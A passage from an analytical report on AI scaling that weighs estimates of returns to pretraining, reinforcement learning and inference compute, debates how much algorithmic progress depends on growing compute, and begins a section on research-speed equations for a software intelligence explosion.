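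This is correct for any one year, but the reductions in required compute compound. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in just over two years. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore keep improving its models at a steady rate even if returns to compute are logarithmic. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, algorithmic progress would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), equivalent to about 7 points on the index.

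The remaining reply is that a small improvement may be very valuable if it lets a model do a job unaided. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki writes that an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce groundbreaking results. Ord also allows that financial returns could grow quickly even while technical measures improve slowly.

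How quickly a model's value must grow with its time horizon depends on the elasticity of time horizon with respect to compute. If time horizon rises as the 0.454 power of compute, value has to rise as at least the 2.2 power of time horizon to keep up with the compute used to train the model. With an elasticity of 0.9, a power of 1.1 would be enough. A model that can work alone for a week is plausibly worth far more than seven times as much as one that can work alone for a day, but this can't be inferred from the scaling laws.

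Ord's argument is therefore strongest as evidence that progress requires very large proportional increases in compute and algorithmic efficiency. It doesn't imply that progress will slow while both continue to improve at their past rates, but a forecaster has to ask how long they can.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Until recently, outsiders knew little about how the pretraining loss of leading models had changed since GPT-4. Pachocki's post included a plot of the loss (which it calls log-perplexity) of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on OpenAI's internal code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

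The improvement was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a lot by GPT-6.2.

Capability rose a great deal during the flat period. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, scores 2.65. That is a gain of about 25 index points, or a nearly 50-fold increase in time horizon by their fitted line. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, and from the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 is much later and more capable.

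The flat stretch isn't evidence that more pretraining compute had stopped improving models, because OpenAI seems to have added little of it. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such a run would have required at least 200,000 advanced chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all purposes. Developers had also found ways to improve performance with less compute.

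The fall in loss during 2026 doesn't measure the return to compute either. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to AI that helps with the research. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much compute each model took, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from compute rather than better methods.

Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out data.

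Separately, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and a better model could show the same loss per token as an older one. Some of the apparent stagnation after GPT-4 would then be spurious, unless OpenAI corrected for the change. The change would not explain the later fall if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer.

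Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested comparing developers this way when the company published its own result. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. To estimate a return to compute from such figures, researchers would also need each model's training compute, ideally for several model sizes trained with the same recipe.

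## Do reinforcement learning and compute at run time bring the same returns?

Most of the improvement in OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 seems to have come after pretraining, partly from further training and partly from letting the finished model work for longer. Forecasters need separate estimates of the returns to these uses of compute, and there is less evidence about those returns than about the returns to pretraining.

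### Where the compute goes after pretraining

The further training consists largely of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, and a program marks every answer right or wrong. The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for that problem, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. This cycle repeats with new problems, thousands of times in a long run.

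After training, developers and customers can use more inference compute on each task. The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. The model can also attempt the task many times, which helps if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Developers also run many agents at once, each a copy of the model that works through a series of steps using software tools. The agents can divide up a problem and share what they find.

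Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning work together. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built on it. When both models reasoned at the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

A slope measured on pretraining need not apply to reinforcement learning or to compute at run time. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets one score for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The return also depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it gives 16 answers to a problem in training and all are right, or all are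 wrong, it learns nothing from that problem.

### Fitted curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) comparing methods of reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper uses this curve instead of a power law because it gave much more stable fits.

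For the paper's best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, the model achieves half of the gain possible with that recipe at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 99% at ten times.

In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. But the curve's ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

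Other researchers report gains that rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and show no ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes this pattern for the company's own model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report it for small models that they trained on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They chose a straight line because most of their runs were too short to reach a plateau, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

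In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brought a larger gain for models that had seen more pretraining data. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the compute budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If this holds for leading models, the return to reinforcement learning depends on how much pretraining came before it, and a forecaster who holds one fixed while the other grows will misjudge the returns to both.

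In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to each of two training runs. The two fitted about equally well, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. If the two curves already diverge at twice the compute, a good fit is weak evidence of what happens at a hundred times the compute.

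In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law to the share of problems that a model fails, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The failure rate fell faster with compute in larger models, although this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. Training on mathematics helped with unfamiliar mathematics problems but barely helped with code or science, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. A curve for one subject is therefore a poor guide to general capability.

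The apparent returns to compute in reinforcement learning depend on the scale used to measure performance, as much as they do in pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and rated them with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict who will win. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. By the usual Elo convention, a gain of that size multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four, so the odds follow a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.6. The agents' scores within the games did not follow a predictable curve. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

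People also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) cites experiments in which the original model overtook the trained one once both had enough attempts at each problem, somewhere between 8 and 400. If this result held generally, pretraining would limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

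Later results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues often found the same pattern in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before on hard puzzles, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

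### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Apart from Meta's results with Muse Spark, these curves don't come from leading commercial models. Ord's estimate is based on OpenAI's models, but it relies on values read from the company's charts. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 with two plots of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

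OpenAI's later charts show roughly the same relationship. During the training of o1 and its successor o3, accuracy on a version of the same test rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord's figure is a round number, however. The accuracies just given imply that a gain of 60 percentage points would take about 4,000 times the compute on the first chart and 7,000 times on the second, both still far more than a hundredfold.

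Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase takes it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, which raises the total training bill by only 9%. Once it matches pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that leading developers were probably close to that point and could perhaps afford one or two more jumps. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had reached a similar conclusion. Reinforcement learning compute was then growing tenfold every few months, and Epoch AI expected it to grow only about fourfold a year once it caught up with total training compute.

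Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. It objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts that give little information about their axes. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the cost, and methods have probably improved since. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

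This is a serious objection, because the slope determines how many tenfold increases in compute a given gain requires. If the slope were twice as steep, the gain would require two tenfold increases instead of four, and Ord's 10,000-fold would become 100-fold, the same as for inference. Progress since Ord wrote doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell during 2026.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

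Ord needed an exchange rate between training and inference to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. One of his two sources was *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They estimated how far developers could reduce one kind of compute by using more of the other while keeping performance the same. The table converts their largest ranges into multiples.

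| Technique | Range of training compute | Matching range of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Tree search (exploring many possible continuations) | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning (removing parts of the trained network) | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 16-fold | 5-fold |

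The range was by far the widest for repeated attempts when checking answers takes little compute. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain-of-thought reasoning, which has since become central to how leading models use inference compute.

A newer estimate, from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, is that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, which is close to the row for expensive checking. This substitution has limits, because performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period, although that number has risen over time. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget, and their advantage per token was greatest on long, difficult tasks.

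Ord assumes that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth 100 times the training compute. Given the slopes from o1, reinforcement learning compute would then have to grow a million-fold to match the gain from one early GPT generation, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. These exchange rates can also be used to roughly convert the elasticity of time horizon to training compute, which ranges from 0.45 to 0.75, into elasticities for inference and reinforcement learning compute.

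| Use of compute | Increase worth 100× pretraining | Implied elasticity of time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100-fold | 0.45–0.75 |
| Inference | 1,000-fold | 0.3–0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by Ord's estimate | 1,000,000-fold | 0.15–0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning, at twice that slope | 1,000-fold | 0.3–0.5 |

These exchange rates are only a rough guide, because they come from mathematics tests, board games and other tasks, and nobody has shown that they hold for time horizon. They still suggest that a forecaster who applies the pretraining slope to all compute would overestimate the returns to reinforcement learning and run-time compute.

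A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money each time the model does a task, so Ord expects further progress to bring much higher running costs. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the benchmark FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

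Rising spending per task isn't in itself a sign of diminishing returns, because bigger tasks take more work, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A person also needs more hours for a longer task, so the useful comparison is between the AI's cost and the human's. Using METR's data, Redwood Research finds that the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen from one leading model to the next for tasks at each model's 50% time horizon. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizon has doubled about every three months.

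### Working for longer than in training

The amount of inference compute a model can benefit from may depend on how long its reasoning was during reinforcement learning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, considers a model whose reasoning never exceeded 100,000 tokens in that training. Its performance might improve with longer reasoning only up to that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

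Tillman sets the boundary at a compute per task, N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N each account for 99% of all training compute. If the boundary were the maximum instead, a single enormous training task would distort the comparison. Tillman then uses two numbers to describe performance beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend would have predicted. If accuracy rose by ten points for each tenfold increase in compute below N, and by five points above it, the slope would be 0.5.

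A model without compute extrapolation can handle longer tasks only after training on longer tasks, so the amount spent on reinforcement learning limits its returns to inference compute. With extrapolation, a developer could train the model on tasks of moderate size and then spend thousands of times as much on one important problem. A forecast based on ordinary budgets would miss what the model could do with that larger budget.

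Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked this ability, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps in just a few domains. He expects the highest ceilings in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress.

Outsiders can seldom test this directly because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models' success rates on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute allowed per task. That fits Tillman's account, but it would also fit if the models had trained on tasks of the same length.

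### Do more agents solve harder problems?

Developers can also use more compute on a problem by running more agents. The writer Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion in October 2026 that this mostly increases speed. A thousand agents can finish a thousand separate jobs in the time one agent needs for a single job. But Naam argued that when agents work on one hard problem, the gains from adding more of them often shrink very quickly and may stop.

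Naam ranks possible returns by how much more input it takes to increase output. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the agents, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, and in the worst cases each tenfold increase in input adds less than the one before. Naam places the clearest evidence on larger teams in the logarithmic and worse-than-logarithmic groups, far below the returns that some models of AI research assume for additional researchers. But he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

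A simple model shows why speed and difficulty can behave so differently. Suppose agents work independently and a checker recognises any correct solution. If each agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a single agent has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, at least one of 10,000 agents will solve it 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, 10,000 agents succeed only 1% of the time, and getting back to 63% takes a million agents. So if each step up in difficulty divides the chance by ten, it takes ten times as many agents to solve problems one step harder at the same rate. Returns are therefore logarithmic when measured in steps of difficulty, as Naam suggests.

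Whether that return is poor depends on how valuable each step is. If each step also doubled the task's length in human working time, time horizon would rise as the 0.3 power of the number of agents. Real agents can do better than this model by sharing partial results, or worse if they all make the same mistake.

The most prominent test so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Naam describes a run of about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. A single agent might well have got stuck, and even if it could have found the solution in a century, nobody would have waited that long. Running many agents at once therefore made a very hard problem solvable in practice, even if the extra agents only added speed.

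The result shows that large teams of agents can contribute to the hardest problems, which Naam doesn't deny. It doesn't show how quickly returns diminish as agents are added, because that would take runs on the same problem with, for example, 100 and 1,000 agents. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began only after it upgraded the model, which is some evidence that the quality of the model mattered more than the number of agents. This fits Naam's view if OpenAI didn't greatly enlarge its teams of agents at the same time.

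The run is also a plausible case of compute extrapolation. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at each task, and it would be extremely expensive to train routinely on tasks that take 880,000 agent-hours per attempt.

Mathematics is probably a favourable case for parallel work, since a computer can easily check a formal proof. Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range for repeated attempts when checking was this easy. Where checking is slow or requires judgement, someone has to sort through the output of 10,000 agents, and much of it may go to waste. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem that progress in research generally depends on both how much research effort is available and how much of it people and machines can use at once.

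In Meta's results with Muse Spark, several agents reasoning in parallel outperformed a single agent that reasoned for longer, with a comparable wait for the answer. Comparing them at similar waiting times doesn't show which approach gets more from the same amount of compute.

### The expenditure horizon

Many engineering tasks have no natural end, unlike a proof, which is either correct or not. An agent can always spend more looking for a further improvement. METR proposed a measure for such tasks in *Expenditure Horizon*, published on 21 July 2026. It illustrated the measure with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible.

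The measure concerns the point at which agents become more expensive than people, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. An agent would reach that point if it found the first improvements more cheaply than human engineers but its gains then shrank faster than theirs. The point therefore depends on prices as well as returns. If inference became cheaper, agents would stay competitive on larger projects even if each improvement took as much compute as before.

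METR's study predates Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performs similarly with 26% fewer compute steps on average and wastes less effort on dead ends. Both changes would directly affect the horizon.

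## How much of the gain credited to better algorithms needs more compute?

Growth in compute explains only part of the growth in AI capability, and forecasters usually credit the rest to better algorithms. If some of those algorithms work well only in very large training runs, part of their contribution depended on the extra compute. A forecaster who ignores this will expect too much progress once compute stops growing.

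### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Researchers seldom observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They estimate how much growth in training compute should have raised capability, and attribute the rest of the rise to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure total factor productivity the same way, as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain.

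For time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues rearrange their growth equation to give

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (growth of time horizon ÷ ε) − growth of training compute,

where ε is again the elasticity of time horizon to training compute. With time horizon doubling every seven months and training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, as before, the inferred rate of algorithmic progress depends entirely on the assumed elasticity.

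| Assumed elasticity | Implied yearly growth of effective compute | Inferred yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 52.5-fold | 11.7-fold |
| 0.45 | 14.0-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 0.60 | 7.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.75 | 4.9-fold | 1.1-fold |

Assuming too low an elasticity overstates the rate of algorithmic progress, and assuming too high an elasticity understates it. Comparisons within model families support elasticities of roughly 0.45 to 0.75. Over that range, estimated algorithmic progress falls from a tripling of efficiency every year at the low end to almost no improvement at the high end.

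### From 3-fold to 10-fold a year

Many forecasters use the estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of that figure, fitted scaling laws with added terms for algorithmic progress to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard tests of text prediction. It found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

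This estimate may itself rest on an incorrect return to data. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers' choice of dataset size may be related to the quality of their algorithms, which would bias the regression. The estimated exponent for data is only about 0.04, which looks too low compared with experiments that hold algorithms fixed. Under Whitfill's first-pass correction, the study overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, and the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

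Researchers can avoid the residual by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute, but few pairs are usable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that fivefold reduction would imply an implausible gain of more than 200-million-fold (5¹²) a year.

Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho called Whitfill's criticism potentially devastating, but still thought that progress of several-fold a year was likely because different methods all supported that conclusion. His best guess was 10-fold a year for all of training, including better data and the training that follows pretraining, though he said the number might change from one day to the next.

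| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, with updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, including some later training | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including data | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The similarity of the two lower figures only weakly supports either one, because they cover different kinds of progress and both have very wide ranges. Other figures of about 3-fold a year measure something different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of an estimate based on falling prices, which measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

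Ho also noticed that a 10-fold gain each year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' algorithms do not look that different.

Better training data could account for part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the change in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the change in public datasets over roughly the same years. The naive reading of their result, they say, is that most progress in the period came from data. Ho thinks data probably explains why capability kept rising in the year before his review, when training compute grew little. The other possible explanation for the gap is a few algorithms whose advantage grows with compute.

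### Experiments on old and new algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's leading language models. They replaced one innovation at a time with an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

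Most innovations saved little compute. The current method of normalising signals inside the network saved the most, reducing the compute needed 1.87-fold compared with an older arrangement. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) reduced it 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The savings also overlapped, since reverting four changes together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

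Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers commonly used before 2017. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test, including better data, raised the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

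To find the missing gains, they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. Loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell as a power law in compute, with these exponents:

- 0.093 for the modern Transformer
- 0.089 for a Transformer with older components
- 0.067 for the LSTM

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the later refinements help by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM's slope is shallower, so the gap between it and the Transformers widens with scale. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

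Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352-fold, and switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data contributed 3.7-fold. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the total.

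That 88% is larger than the share that needed more compute, because the Transformer already beat the LSTM in small runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was about 20-fold, which is a little over a third of 3,360-fold on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the gain appeared only as developers scaled beyond 10^16 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept scaling, but about 1.3-fold a year for those who stayed at 10^16 FLOP.

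### How far to trust the extrapolation

The large multiples come from extending a measured difference in slopes over about five orders of magnitude of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their share is more reliable than the total. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000-fold, and some discussions still use that number.

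Better tuning might also improve the LSTM's slope, since few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. The 3.7-fold gain from dividing compute better was calculated with Hoffmann's formula. The calculation assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, but for many models only the developer knows whether that is true.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate leaves out some effects that would raise the scale-dependent share. They gave mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning on reasoning. Forethought expects gains from this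 training to depend on scale too, because a model must already succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a separate check, because its rules fix the model's size and training data as well as the target loss. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses the speedrun's records and the original GPT-2 to estimate that the FLOP needed to reach that loss fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Growth in model size cannot have contributed to that fall. The figure may be somewhat high as a measure of general progress, since contestants tune their methods to the contest and its founder expects some of those methods not to work at larger sizes. Progress at a fixed scale is slower than the usual estimates, but 1.6-fold a year still compounds to almost 30-fold over seven years.

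### If compute stopped growing

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two formulas for capability C, with algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. The conventional one is

C = A · T.

Better algorithms multiply capability by the same factor whether compute grows or not. Their extreme case of scale dependence is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms still help as long as A is below T. Beyond that point, developers lack the compute to exploit them, and capability stays at T² until compute grows. With arbitrary units:

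| Situation | A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve, compute fixed | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Both improve | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

While A is no greater than T, the two formulas give identical results, so a researcher who calculated A as C/T from data in such a period could not tell which formula was true. The formulas diverge only when algorithms get ahead of compute, which forecasters expect to happen if AI automates research faster than companies can add chips.

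Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues conclusively rule out the conventional formula. Ho is more cautious, because the result comes from one paper with small models and might change at larger scales. The experiments are good evidence that a single multiplier for all scales is wrong, but they do not show a change as abrupt as the one predicted by the formula with the minimum. In the fitted curves, the Transformer keeps an advantage at every size tested.

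Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why algorithmic progress may depend less on compute than history suggests. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up, which gave them both a reason to look for such algorithms and the means to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look instead for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. An AI improving itself on a fixed stock of chips might also look for such methods, and could then progress faster than the historical record suggests for fixed compute.

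Nobody has tested how much progress researchers would make if they focused on improving algorithms at fixed compute. Ho suspects that large improvements of this kind are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found more of them already. But leading developers have had little reason to focus on looking for them while their compute budgets were growing several-fold a year, so their record is weaker evidence of this difficulty than it might seem.

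### Davidson's reply

The question matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the stock of compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In many models, whether one occurs depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown relative to research effort. If growing compute inflated the measured efficiency gains, those models overstate the chance of an explosion.

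Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the correction is probably small because of how AI companies are likely to measure their progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient.

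To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would run the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain would then be 2.5-fold, and the growth rate would fall by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale.

The correction is modest because the comparison is with last year's algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain, the same series does not improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers. A company that compares each model with its recent predecessors therefore leaves out the Transformer's widening lead over the LSTM.

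The measured exponents also suggest that frequent measurement limits this inflation. If a developer discovered something as scale-dependent as the Transformer and then tripled its compute before measuring the gain, the extra compute would inflate the measured gain about 1.5-fold. A thousandfold increase would inflate it about 15-fold.

Davidson's argument depends on a guess that rumours of 10-fold yearly gains come from companies' internal calculations of this kind. His argument is a weaker defence of the 3-fold figure from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, because the data behind that figure span more than a decade of growing compute. Many estimates of the returns to research use the 3-fold figure.

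The argument concerns how much an algorithm helps once developers have it, but finding the algorithm may also need compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent improvement can look unimpressive in small trials, or even make a model worse, so researchers without large budgets may discard it. Forethought points out that large runs make such improvements easier to notice. A company with fixed compute could therefore miss some algorithms, and Davidson's correction would not account for that loss.

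Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would largely settle the size of the correction: the scaling curve for last year's algorithms, and the performance of this year's algorithms at both last year's and this year's compute. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, and for the training compute of models released since 2024. If a 3.3-fold gain shrank to 2.5-fold at last year's compute, that would support Davidson, while a drop to 1.2-fold would mean that most of that year's algorithmic progress needed the extra compute.

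## How much faster does research go with more compute?

Finding better algorithms takes researchers, trial runs and, increasingly, AI models that do part of the work. Forecasters describe this search with an equation from the economics of innovation. They use it to estimate how much faster research goes with more compute, and whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips.

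### The research equation

The standard form is

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β),

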